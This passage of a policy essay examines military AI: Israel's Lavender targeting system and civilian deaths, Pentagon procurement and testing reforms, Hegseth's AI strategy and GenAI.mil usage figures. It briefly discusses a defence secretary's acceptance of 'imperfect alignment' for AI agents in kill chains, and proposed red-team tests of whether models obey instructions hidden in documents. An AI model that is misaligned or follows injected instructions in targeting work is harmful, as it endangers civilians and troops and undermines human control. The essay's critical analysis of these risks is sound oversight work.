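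If policy was the main cause, deaths should have risen as soon as the rules changed, including in strikes on real militants. The evidence for this is much stronger. Immediately after the October 7 attack, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to The Nightly's summary of a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Times interviewed more than 100 people, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. The military also dropped a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. In 2014, it had accepted one civilian death for a senior militant, according to a former IDF legal adviser.

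When limits on bystander deaths are this high, more accurate targeting makes little difference to the number of civilians killed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes and 15 bystanders die in each. If Lavender was wrong about 10 of the targets, 1,510 civilians die. Software that correctly left out those 10 homes would save 160 people, and 1,350 would still die. If it replaced those homes with the homes of 10 real militants, 1,500 would die. Actual strikes varied widely, with many killing far fewer than 15 bystanders and some killing far more.

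An organization that measured itself by output would likely relax its standards whenever it ran short of targets, regardless of the evidence about the people on the list. B.'s account of the lower threshold and the officer's 1,200 additions both fit that pattern. But anger could have had the same effect. Two days after the attack, the IDF's spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy," and several officers described a mood of revenge. The best evidence that pressure for output had its own effect is that the targets division already existed, and Kochavi was already boasting about its productivity, before the war.

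The three causes also reinforce each other. Sullivan points out that the law of war judges civilian harm one strike at a time. Each additional lawful target therefore permits more civilian deaths, even if the software makes no mistakes. The relaxed rules probably explain most of the deaths in each strike, while the AI tools and the demand for targets help explain why there were so many strikes and so few checks. To measure each effect, investigators would need the IDF's records of each target's source, the person's score and who died. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

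The army as a whole kept control of Lavender. Officers raised and lowered the threshold, and one of Abraham's sources said the army ended the mass strikes on junior militants mainly to save bombs. But when Lavender marked the wrong man, the officer reviewing him had neither the time nor the information to correct the error. Commanders had accepted this loss of control over individual strikes in order to move faster. It could happen with any software that produces targets faster than people can check them, including Maven, which US forces used against Iran in 2026.

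### New accounts in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work interprets earlier reporting. The IEMed (2025) yearbook describes Habsora and Lavender as aids for building target profiles. In a September 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. If so, the tools were useful to the army partly as justification, and their accuracy would have mattered less to it. The IDF updated its public explanation of both tools in October 2026 and still says its data technology makes military action more precise.

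In *NAZA*, a documentary awaiting global release, 24 Israeli intelligence personnel describe automated targeting and preapproved numbers of civilian deaths, according to Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026). That is four times as many people as Abraham interviewed, though the two groups may overlap. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has responded by demanding criminal indictments, which could discourage other officers from confirming or disputing the accounts of the 24.

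## The 2025 overhaul of Pentagon buying and testing

Pentagon officials who buy weapons work on programs that last for years, unlike the Israeli intelligence officers who felt pressure to produce more targets within days. They often move to other jobs before troops receive what they bought. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a reform that would keep these officials in their jobs longer and judge them mainly on how quickly they deliver. He had already cut the staff of the independent test office in May.

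### Short tours and long programs

A program manager runs the purchase of one system, such as a missile or a battlefield app. Managers usually rotate out after two or three years, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Department Draft Memo Reveals Major Restructuring of Military Weapons Procurement* (2025), an article on a leaked draft of the reform. The Pentagon expected 79 of its largest programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable systems, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). At that pace, a program would go through four to six managers before troops received anything.

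Managers who report a serious fault have to explain the delay and find money for the repair. If they leave it for later tests to find, they will probably have changed jobs by then. GAO found that programs regularly start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how well the weapon will do in tests. When tests reveal faults, costs rise and schedules slip, and program officials often cite testing as a reason for the delay.

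Short tours probably let officials leave before faults appear, but this is an inference from the length of the tours and the timing of the discoveries. A proper test would compare programs whose managers left early with those whose managers stayed. Rotation may even expose some faults, because a new manager has little reason to defend a predecessor's promises.

In his final memo on buying weapons, Hegseth orders terms of at least four years for program managers, with two-year extensions, according to the law firm Wiley's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. The terms are supposed to match delivery schedules, so more managers would still be in charge when soldiers start using the system. That would be an improvement, if it happens. The Department of War admits in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which accompanied the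 memo, that in many cases it has not followed its own rules on how long managers stay. Schwartz (2026), a procurement specialist, noted that the Pentagon had tried longer terms before. Officers may also avoid the longer posts if these hurt their chances of promotion, as flying drones once did.

### What the reform changed

Hegseth issued the strategy with three memos, on buying weapons, setting requirements and selling arms abroad, according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*. The first memo renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing," the law firm Covington (2025) wrote. It also created a powerful new job, the portfolio acquisition executive.

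Each of these executives is solely accountable for a group of related systems. Previously, a manager who wanted to accept a slightly slower missile to get it a year sooner might have needed approval from several offices. A portfolio executive can make that trade alone, and can also move money from a struggling program to a better one within limits set by Congress. Hegseth promised to keep these executives in their posts longer than their predecessors and said that failure would have "real consequences," according to Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, a transcript of his November 7 speech.

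Hegseth said that every executive's portfolio would have a scorecard that primarily measures how long it takes to get weapons to troops. The under secretary for acquisition chairs monthly reviews of progress. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that, under the draft memo, those reviews were to focus on "combat capability delivery timelines" and competition between companies. The draft also offered officials extra pay for delivering on time, according to The Washington Times (2025). Wiley's summary of the final memo describes the incentives more broadly as tied to outcomes.

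In its strategy, the Department of War says it will work with Congress to fund bonuses for managers who take appropriate risks, and it wants to reward risks "that result in successful outcomes." A bonus paid too early could reward a bad decision. Suppose a manager delivers a drone three months early by dropping a test that would have caught a serious fault one time in ten. The decision will usually look like good judgment, and if the drone does have the fault, the manager may collect the bonus before anyone notices. The Pentagon could avoid much of this problem by paying part of the bonus a year or two after delivery, once units have reported on how the drone performs. Longer terms for managers would make that easier. The strategy leaves how to measure performance to a separate workforce plan.

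Besides speed, Hegseth wants to track how many existing weapons are ready for use, and the scorecards will cover production and the use of commercial products. But none of these measures would reveal that an AI system often mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Hegseth said programs would have firm fielding dates, cost ceilings and "reasonable mission effectiveness standards," and that "all other attributes must remain tradable." For AI, those other attributes could include activity logs, unless an official counts them as part of effectiveness. The Army's command network prototype lacked such logs.

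The reform also gives contracting officers less reason to stall. They now work inside program teams and report to the portfolio executives, who are supposed to judge them on results rather than on compliance with regulations.

Hegseth also abolished the process for approving joint requirements, which he said often took more than 300 days to validate a single document. As with Replicator, this is one of the safer ways to save time, since most of those days were spent circulating the document for comments. The change may even help with AI, which is poorly suited to formal requirements.

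It is too soon to know whether these changes work. The Space Force put a third group of its missions under portfolio executives only in July 2026, and most of the programs the executives now run began under the old system.

### Hegseth's case for accepting risk

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon wastes money or buys something that falls short of its specification. Operational risk is the chance that troops lose a battle, or their lives, because they didn't have the right equipment. Hegseth argued that a system with 85 percent of the desired performance, in soldiers' hands now and improved in later versions, was "infinitely better than an unachievable 100% solution" that stayed in testing. He thought work that had taken three to eight years could take less than one.

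An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly argues that falling behind is now a greater danger in weapons buying than overspending or moving faster than the armed services can absorb. Those were the main dangers when the United States had an unchallenged lead in technology, but China is now producing missiles, ships and drones quickly, and some of them seem to match or surpass American ones.

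GAO's figures support Hegseth's complaint about delay. The 12-year average for large programs was up from ten years in 2019, even though the Pentagon rewrote its buying policies in 2020 to emphasize speed. The increase also suggests that telling officials to hurry doesn't necessarily make programs faster. Hegseth began his speech by reading, almost word for word, an attack on Pentagon bureaucracy that Donald Rumsfeld delivered as defense secretary on September 10, 2001.

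The 85 percent argument works best when everyone knows what is missing. Commanders can plan shorter flights for a drone that has 85 percent of the range the Air Force wanted. But if a model identifies 85 percent of vehicles correctly, they need to know which vehicles it gets wrong, and whether it makes more mistakes in rain or when the enemy uses decoys. They can find that out only through testing or in combat, so accepting more acquisition risk without the tests would also increase operational risk.

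Hegseth called testing "essential at certain stages of development" when done early and often, but objected to "testing for the sake of testing." The strategy includes a promise that speed will not compromise technical quality, and plans for better test ranges and equipment. But it also gives portfolio executives direct authority over the testers in their programs, and calls for technical experts to help reduce the testing a weapon needs before certification.

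Bringing testers into the team can help them find problems while the design is still easy to change. For this reason, GAO's December 2025 report recommended involving them from the start, which Patriot's developers failed to do. But an executive judged mainly on delivery time will now supervise the testers whose findings could delay delivery, which makes an outside check more important.

### The independent test office

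On May 27, 2025, six months before the reform, Hegseth weakened the main outside check, the independent test office. He ordered it to drop any work that the law didn't require or that duplicated work elsewhere, and to lay off civilian staff. His order cut the office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June briefing for Congress. The office has since recovered some of the lost capacity. Kane and Chaudhry say the office had seven days to carry out the order, and they describe the cut as roughly half the staff, which could also be correct if many of the authorized posts were vacant.

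The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. By law, the office must approve operational test plans for every major program, so the reduction mostly matters for programs whose oversight is optional. GAO cautioned that the office removed some programs for routine reasons and would have done so without the cuts. GAO identified a risk that faults would go unnoticed, but it did not report that the reorganization had already let a faulty weapon reach troops.

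The office's coverage is thinnest on the fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, where it oversees 15 of about 110 efforts. Congress created this route in the fiscal 2016 defense authorization act for prototypes and for proven technology that the Pentagon can put into production quickly. Programs on it skip many of the usual documents and reviews and normally have five years to finish. GAO asked Congress to consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee these programs and others outside the major programs, such as classified ones.

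The November reform would make the middle tier even faster. The Department of War plans to let more junior officials approve programs and to replace the advisory boards that review them with a digital system. The system will flag programs with worrying data on cost, schedule or performance, and senior officials will hold a review only if a program needs one. This should spare sound programs many meetings. But the system can't flag an AI's poor performance in bad weather if nobody has tested for it.

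Programs outside the office's oversight can still be tested extensively, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each have an operational test organization that runs the trials. In its strategy, the Pentagon presents the change as returning oversight to the services for most programs, with fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who test weapons. That goal is sensible, especially if two offices were reviewing the same test plan. But these programs lose a reviewer who doesn't work for the service that wants the weapon and who can report problems to Congress.

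That reviewer does not guarantee safety. Congress established the office in 1983, a year before the Army fielded Patriot, yet Patriot's identification problems remained in 2003, when they killed people. Finding faults helps only if someone is required to fix them. Still, the Army would probably have found it harder to leave those problems unfixed if a well-staffed outside office had kept reporting them to Congress.

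GAO raised two practical problems that could affect AI in particular. The office relies on a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to run its store of digital test data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own. Without old test results, it is hard to tell whether a new version of a model is worse than earlier ones. The office may also need more secure workspace to oversee classified programs, such as those of Replicator's successor.

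### The Responsible AI office

The Responsible AI Division within the Chief Digital and AI Office gives the rest of the department guidance and tools for assessing AI, so it should be able to provide some of the AI expertise that the test office lacks. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the division, but it had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on GAO's October review. One of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office reorganized after its 2025 move, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

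The same review found that the council meant to coordinate this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, struggled to learn how others were setting up their oversight. The lapse started before Hegseth took office, so his reforms can't have caused it, and the department seems to have already been in the habit of neglecting this work.

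GAO recommended that the department define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The department's formal reply was an email agreeing with both recommendations. But although the council had resumed its meetings, it still had no charter when GAO reported, according to Bot Mutiny, and the officials who would have to hire people had already said that they probably wouldn't.

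The Pentagon also fell behind on its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Of the plan's 64 tasks, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared the completion rate, about 55 percent, with the department's goals of 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by the end of fiscal 2026. The department counted completed tasks, such as appointing a person to lead the work in each organization, but had no measure of whether the tasks made its AI more trustworthy.

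Some parts of the department were doing better. GAO asked ten of them, including the services and Special Operations Command, about one use of AI each, and nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to. But the Marine Corps reported that the tools for assessing responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that companies disclosed too little about the data behind their proprietary models or how the models worked. GAO acknowledged that the ten hand-picked examples don't represent all 378 uses of AI. They do suggest that filling the seven vacant posts wouldn't be enough, because the new staff would still need access to the models.

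### The bodies that Congress ordered

Congress tried to fill some of these gaps in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act provided for a sandbox, a closed environment for testing AI safely; a team from several offices to evaluate models; and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, none of the three existed on August 18, 2026, although all their deadlines had passed. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, but a missed legal deadline is fairly easy to check. The status of all three in December is unconfirmed.

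The act also directed the Pentagon to set up an AI institute at a university, but the institute is for basic research and training, so it would not regularly test the models that troops use. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for permanent testing centers at universities and federally funded laboratories, some of which already evaluate classified systems.

The missed deadlines show how a bureaucracy can be hasty and slow at the same time. Officials get little credit for setting up a new evaluation team, which may later delay a project their superiors want. In January 2026 the Pentagon did announce a board that can waive many of the department's testing and purchasing rules.

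### Testing a model that keeps changing

Restoring the old testing system wouldn't be enough. A traditional operational test takes place after engineers have settled the design. This works well for a missile, because the thousandth missile should behave much like the ones tested.

A new version of a generative AI model may be better on average but worse at one military task, such as reading damaged vehicle markings. If a test takes six months and the developer updates the model every three, the results will apply to a version that is two updates old. Testers also can't try every use of a general-purpose model in advance.

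If a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate in those conditions is below about 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The results don't automatically apply to the next version, or to the same version in a different climate. Testers can quickly run a model on 3,000 stored images, but they can't hold 3,000 field exercises with soldiers every few months.

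The practical answer is probably to combine the two, with a large automated test for every new version and exercises with troops for major changes or more dangerous uses. Kane and Chaudhry propose something similar. They would compare each version with human analysts on classified data, try to make it invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a document, and measure how carefully operators check its answers when they have to work fast. The Pentagon now relies heavily on tests from the companies, which have an obvious interest in good results.

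GAO had already recommended similar testing for weapons generally, with repeated tests throughout development, regular feedback from users and "digital twins," computer models that closely copy a real system. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases had some of these practices, but its policies for major programs and the middle tier, where most of the money for weapons goes, largely lacked them. In March 2025, Hegseth made the software route the preferred one for all software development, so many AI tools should fall under the stronger software policy. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

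Slow reviews also create safety risks. Authorizing software for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported a wait of less than six months. By the time an official signs, the approved version may be out of date, and soldiers can be stuck with errors that the company has already fixed. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore grant quick provisional security approval, as long as a separate test of the model's capabilities remains compulsory. A security review determines whether software endangers the network, but not whether it can perform tasks such as distinguishing tanks from tractors.

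The reformers' strongest argument is that delay can kill people too. If a new defense against drones would save ten soldiers a month, waiting three months for a final test would lead to 30 deaths. If the test has a one in ten chance of finding a dangerous fault, waiting is worthwhile only if that fault would otherwise kill more than 300 people. For protective equipment in the middle of a war, it is often right not to wait, as Robert Gates decided with armored trucks in Iraq.

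The same calculation can give a very different result for software that helps choose targets. The possible harm is much larger, because a fault could kill civilians or friendly troops in strike after strike before anyone noticed the pattern. In peacetime, a three-month delay might cause no deaths. Hegseth would probably reply that nobody knows when the next war will start, and that a military that waits for it will have nothing ready. That is a good reason to start tests early and pay for enough testers to finish them quickly, but a much weaker reason to cut the test office first.

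## The January 2026 AI strategy and its adoption targets

On January 9, 2026, two months after he announced the overhaul of weapons buying, Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), which applied the same preference for speed to AI. He wants an "AI-first" military that redesigns its work around AI rather than adding AI to existing routines. Unlike Replicator, which had one target and one date, the strategy has many targets and deadlines. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI and how much people use it, and he tied funding to some of those measurements.

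### The case for hurrying

Hegseth describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins." As part of this argument, he wants the services to learn from operators by giving them AI, collecting their comments within days and sending out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt." Patriot's developers, by contrast, consulted operators too late. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

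The administration also argues that earlier caution left useful tools unused. Michael's deputy, James Mazol, told a conference that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump returned to office in January 2025. They relied on "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. By then the public had been using commercial chatbots for about two years.

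A bureaucracy can delay AI by writing too little policy as well as too much. In late 2024, the DoD Inspector General found that two documents meant to define the Chief Digital and AI Office's responsibilities were still drafts. As a result, other offices didn't clearly know who was responsible for what, and the department might not have been getting the full benefit of AI.

Michael's favorite example of a benefit is faster paperwork. At an event covered by Fortune (2026), he said AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours, compared with 200 hours of staff time without it. The department owed Congress about 500 such reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. If his figures are right, staff could spend another 40 hours checking every number in the draft and still save 155 hours. That leaves enough time for careful work, but superiors would have to ask for it. Hale (2026), *Pentagon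 officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, has more relaxed advice in its headline: "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can."

### What the memorandum rewards

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects," which range from drone swarms to office software. Each has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. Each project's intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to choose at least three more projects to follow at the same pace. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks this larger group "by speed and impact."

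The monthly ranking counts both speed and impact, but speed will probably dominate because impact takes longer to show and is easier to dispute. Hegseth also writes that failure should accelerate learning. That could be one of the memorandum's most useful ideas for safety, because people who expect punishment tend to hide faults. But under the ranking, a project leader who reports a fault may fall behind one who hasn't looked for any.

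The best-known target is the 30-day rule, under which the department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies to make this possible, though nobody has to deploy every model. He also made deployment within 30 days a "primary procurement criterion," so a company that can't keep up may lose business.

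The rule makes sense because slow approvals can leave soldiers with outdated models. Millions of people also start finding faults in a model once it is public, before the military gets it. But they won't find out how well it reads an intelligence report on enemy air defenses, so somebody in the Pentagon has to test that quickly and often. Eight companies have been authorized since May 2026 to supply frontier models for the department's most highly classified networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each released a new version every three months, testers would face 32 a year, or about one every 11 days.

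The Chief Digital and AI Office must create "usage and mission impact metrics," and officials are to rely principally on these when they decide which AI projects to fund and which to drop. This is meant to work like a market, in which people stop using bad products and the sellers run out of money. It is a sensible way to get rid of software that nobody wants, and usage may well be a more reliable measure than a program manager's slides. But it only works when people are free to stop using the product, because if a colonel orders everyone to log in, the usage figures mostly measure compliance with the order.

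Hegseth also put pressure on training exercises. If an exercise doesn't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the Pentagon's director of cost assessment will review its funding, which gives planners a reason to add some AI. Yet a headquarters also needs to practice without it, in case an enemy jams the network or the software is faulty. Staff who haven't practiced this might be unable to switch off a bad system without stopping their own work. Hegseth doesn't define "meaningfully," so officials could avoid this problem by counting exercises in which someone turns the AI off halfway through.

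Other clauses make it harder to refuse. An official who denies the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the denial to Michael within seven days. Michael also had to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorizations, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification."

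The board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons programs. But many AI tools aren't major programs, and department policy, not law, requires much of their testing. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, and Hegseth lists no exceptions to the board's power. He also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the board has waived a pointless form or a useful test.

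Even critics of the strategy see a need for something like the board. Kane and Chaudhry write that the barriers the Pentagon has removed were "long overdue for removal." They object that a waiver can't supply the engineers, computers and test data that the department lacks. For example, Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's security approvals, but in practice they often still repeat the whole review.

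### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ..." He doesn't define alignment, which has at least two plausible meanings here.

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's aims and behavior match what its developers or users intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was telling the department to tolerate some misalignment in exchange for speed. In office language, alignment means agreement among plans and organizations. Hegseth uses the word this way elsewhere in the memorandum, when he describes his orders as "aligned with" the president's AI plan and tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" the new strategy. On this reading, he only meant that officials shouldn't wait for everyone to agree.

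The technical meaning seems somewhat more likely, because AI researchers use phrases like "imperfect alignment" and the next paragraph is about frontier models. But the previous sentence is about cycle times and adoption rates, where the office meaning would fit.

If he did mean technical alignment, the judgment is too general to be of much use. It is easy to accept for a chatbot that fills in travel forms, since a misaligned one would do little harm. Imperfect alignment could be far more dangerous in Agent Network, one of the seven projects, which develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Moving slowly could also be more dangerous there if an enemy had similar agents, so an official would have to compare the two risks for each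 use.

Under Hegseth's memorandum, officials will have monthly figures on speed, but he doesn't ask for an error rate or a test of whether a model follows its instructions under pressure. The only aspect of a model's behavior he orders benchmarks for is its "objectivity," by which he mainly means freedom from ideological tuning. The impact metrics could cover errors if the Chief Digital and AI Office designs them that way. The memorandum is evidence that a defense secretary may have accepted misalignment in exchange for speed, but not that any system the Pentagon uses is misaligned.

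### Who runs the push

Michael runs most of the strategy. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the Chief Digital and AI Office under him in August 2025, and analysts disagreed about whether the move would help.

The department has changed its AI office's place in the hierarchy before. The first such office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was placed under the chief information officer in 2018. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced it with the present office, which reported directly to her. She later said this was meant to give the office more power. The Congressional Research Service calls the 2025 decision to have it report to an under secretary instead "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the center's first director, thought the force would take the decision to mean that AI "isn't a priority." Supporters replied that a single chief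 for research and deployment could get AI "from laboratory to battlefield" more easily. There was a precedent for Shanahan's concern. The Defense Innovation Unit, which later ran Replicator, had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this reduced its influence. Congress eventually required its director to report directly to the defense secretary.

Both sides wanted the department to adopt AI quickly but disagreed about which arrangement would be faster. The January memorandum makes Shanahan's worry look less serious. In it, Hegseth told the office to act as a "Wartime CDAO" (the office's initials), gave it authority to release almost any of the department's data to cleared users, and had its monthly reports go to the deputy secretary as well as to Michael.

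That debate largely missed another weakness in the arrangement. Michael receives the reports on speed, supervises the office that measures usage and oversees responsible AI, and is in charge of setting up the board that waives requirements. Suppose a tester in the Chief Digital and AI Office wants two more months with a model, and a project leader wants to deploy it now. Both answer to Michael, whom Hegseth has told to remove barriers. Michael could side with the tester, but he would be delaying a project whose progress he has to defend. He doesn't control the independent test office, but Hegseth had already cut its staff.

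### Two million users

GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, is a website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work, including work with sensitive documents. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By February 2026, all the services had made it their preferred system of this kind. The Chief Digital and AI Office set up a task force to spread its use, and the task force has worked with units including the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

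Officials have announced large user counts for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. CDAO's *Organization*, an undated history on the office's website, lists one million users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 prompts per user. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users by early July. On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day." That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said the site had more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

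These figures can't all be right if they count the same thing. Two million people can't use a site in one week if only 1.7 million have ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating the July number, or the larger figure may count accounts or visits rather than people. The 1.5 million "daily" users in June were probably everyone who had logged in at least once, since Mazol counted only a third as many near-daily users three months later. The starting point is also unclear, because Mazol says 80,000 people were using older tools in January 2025, but Constantin gives the same number for GenAI.mil's launch in December.

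Mazol's figure of half a million users, about one in six of the department's three million people, is the most useful of these numbers. Orders alone are unlikely to make that many people use a tool almost every day for months, so many of them presumably find it helpful.

### What a user count measures

A count of users shows whether people can get access to a tool and are willing to try it, which is useful to know after years in which few people in the department used generative AI. But the count doesn't show what people used the tool for, whether its answers were right, or whether users noticed when they were wrong.

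A unit could raise its AI usage without doing better work. Suppose a headquarters has 200 staff, and 60 of them use GenAI.mil in a typical week. The commander hears that 30 percent is low and orders everyone to write their weekly status report with it. Each report used to take 20 minutes to write, and three people each spent two minutes reading it. With AI, writing takes five minutes and checking the draft takes ten, but the reports are longer, so each reader needs five minutes.

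| Weekly time, in minutes | Before | With AI, checked | With AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 200 reports | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Reading them | 1,200 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 5,200 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Usage has risen from 30 to 100 percent. The writers do save a quarter of their time, so even a survey of users would support the commander. But the headquarters as a whole spends over 13 more hours a week on the reports, which contain no more information than before.

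The easiest way to save a meaningful amount of time is to stop checking the drafts, which would cut the total time well below the original level without changing the usage figure. The commander would only learn of the problem when a wrong number in one of the reports led to a bad decision. In a busy office, a usage target can easily lead staff to trust AI too much.

Better measures would compare finished work. The headquarters could have some sections write reports with AI and others without it, then count the errors and the total hours spent, including readers' time. This would take more work than counting logins, and the results would be less impressive to announce.

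Using AI also takes money and computing power. Harper reports that by April personnel had built 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil. In September Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said that AI was "getting put into everything," which scared him mainly because the department and the industry didn't have enough computing capacity. He wanted people to choose models of the right size for their work. Counting users gives them no reason to, because someone who uses a frontier model to make an email more polite adds as much to the total as someone who uses it to plan a convoy.

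### Where AI helped, and where it didn't

Accounts from particular jobs are more informative. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said at a conference in November that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" by taking over work that had heavily burdened analysts. But he thought companies had continually overpromised automated analysis, and that in the intelligence community it "doesn't exist today." AI could speed up research and searches, he said, but a person still had to judge what the material meant. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said at the same conference that AI worked best at freeing people from low-value tasks. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports both officials' remarks.

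Damchik gave no accuracy figures for target recognition, so his praise is mostly evidence that AI saves time. Still, he named a task where AI had disappointed him, ten months into a strategy that rewards enthusiasm, so the pressure to adopt AI evidently hasn't stopped everyone from voicing doubts.

In a review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that the Pentagon was among several that weren't yet systematically recording what they had learned. Hegseth's case for speed depends heavily on learning faster than the enemy, which is harder if each unit has to discover for itself that, for example, a model invents references.

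### Late again

The Pentagon has already missed some of its targets. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would join it soon. Both went live nearly nine months later, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The 30-day rule covers new models, not new suppliers, so this delay doesn't strictly break it. But the delay occurred even for ordinary unclassified work, which suggests that 30 days was still an ambition.

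The pace-setting projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 9. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not said where the projects stood. They appear to be the only public source for this, and the Chief Digital and AI Office gives a more positive account. According to the office's history, Swarm Forge, a project to find new ways of fighting with AI, worked with Special Operations Command to take drone capabilities from development to "fielded use with trained operators" in 90 days. Agent Network has started with Indo-Pacific Command and is due to deploy its first targeting agents within a year.

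Both accounts may be partly true. GenAI.mil clearly works, and Swarm Forge may have met its date while other projects didn't. The office's page has no dates within 2026 and no explanation of how the drones were tested. Ninety days is quick for a new drone capability, and if that figure is accurate, Swarm Forge may be a better place to look for premature fielding than GenAI.mil. Stanley doesn't seem to think the department has moved too fast. At an intelligence conference in 2026, he called it "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go," according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

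So far, the fastest publicly visible growth in AI use has been in office work, where a mistake usually does the least harm and a careful reader can still catch it. A cautious planner would start in roughly the same place. But office work may have come first mainly because a website is easier to build than a targeting agent, and in that case its lead won't last.

### Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump pushes in the same direction in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, but uses stronger language about safety. He blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay." He also orders them to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing.

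The definitions are fairly demanding. A robust system must keep performing under varied conditions, including ones outside its intended use. Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed." The president told officials to ensure steerability five months after Hegseth had told them to accept imperfect alignment.

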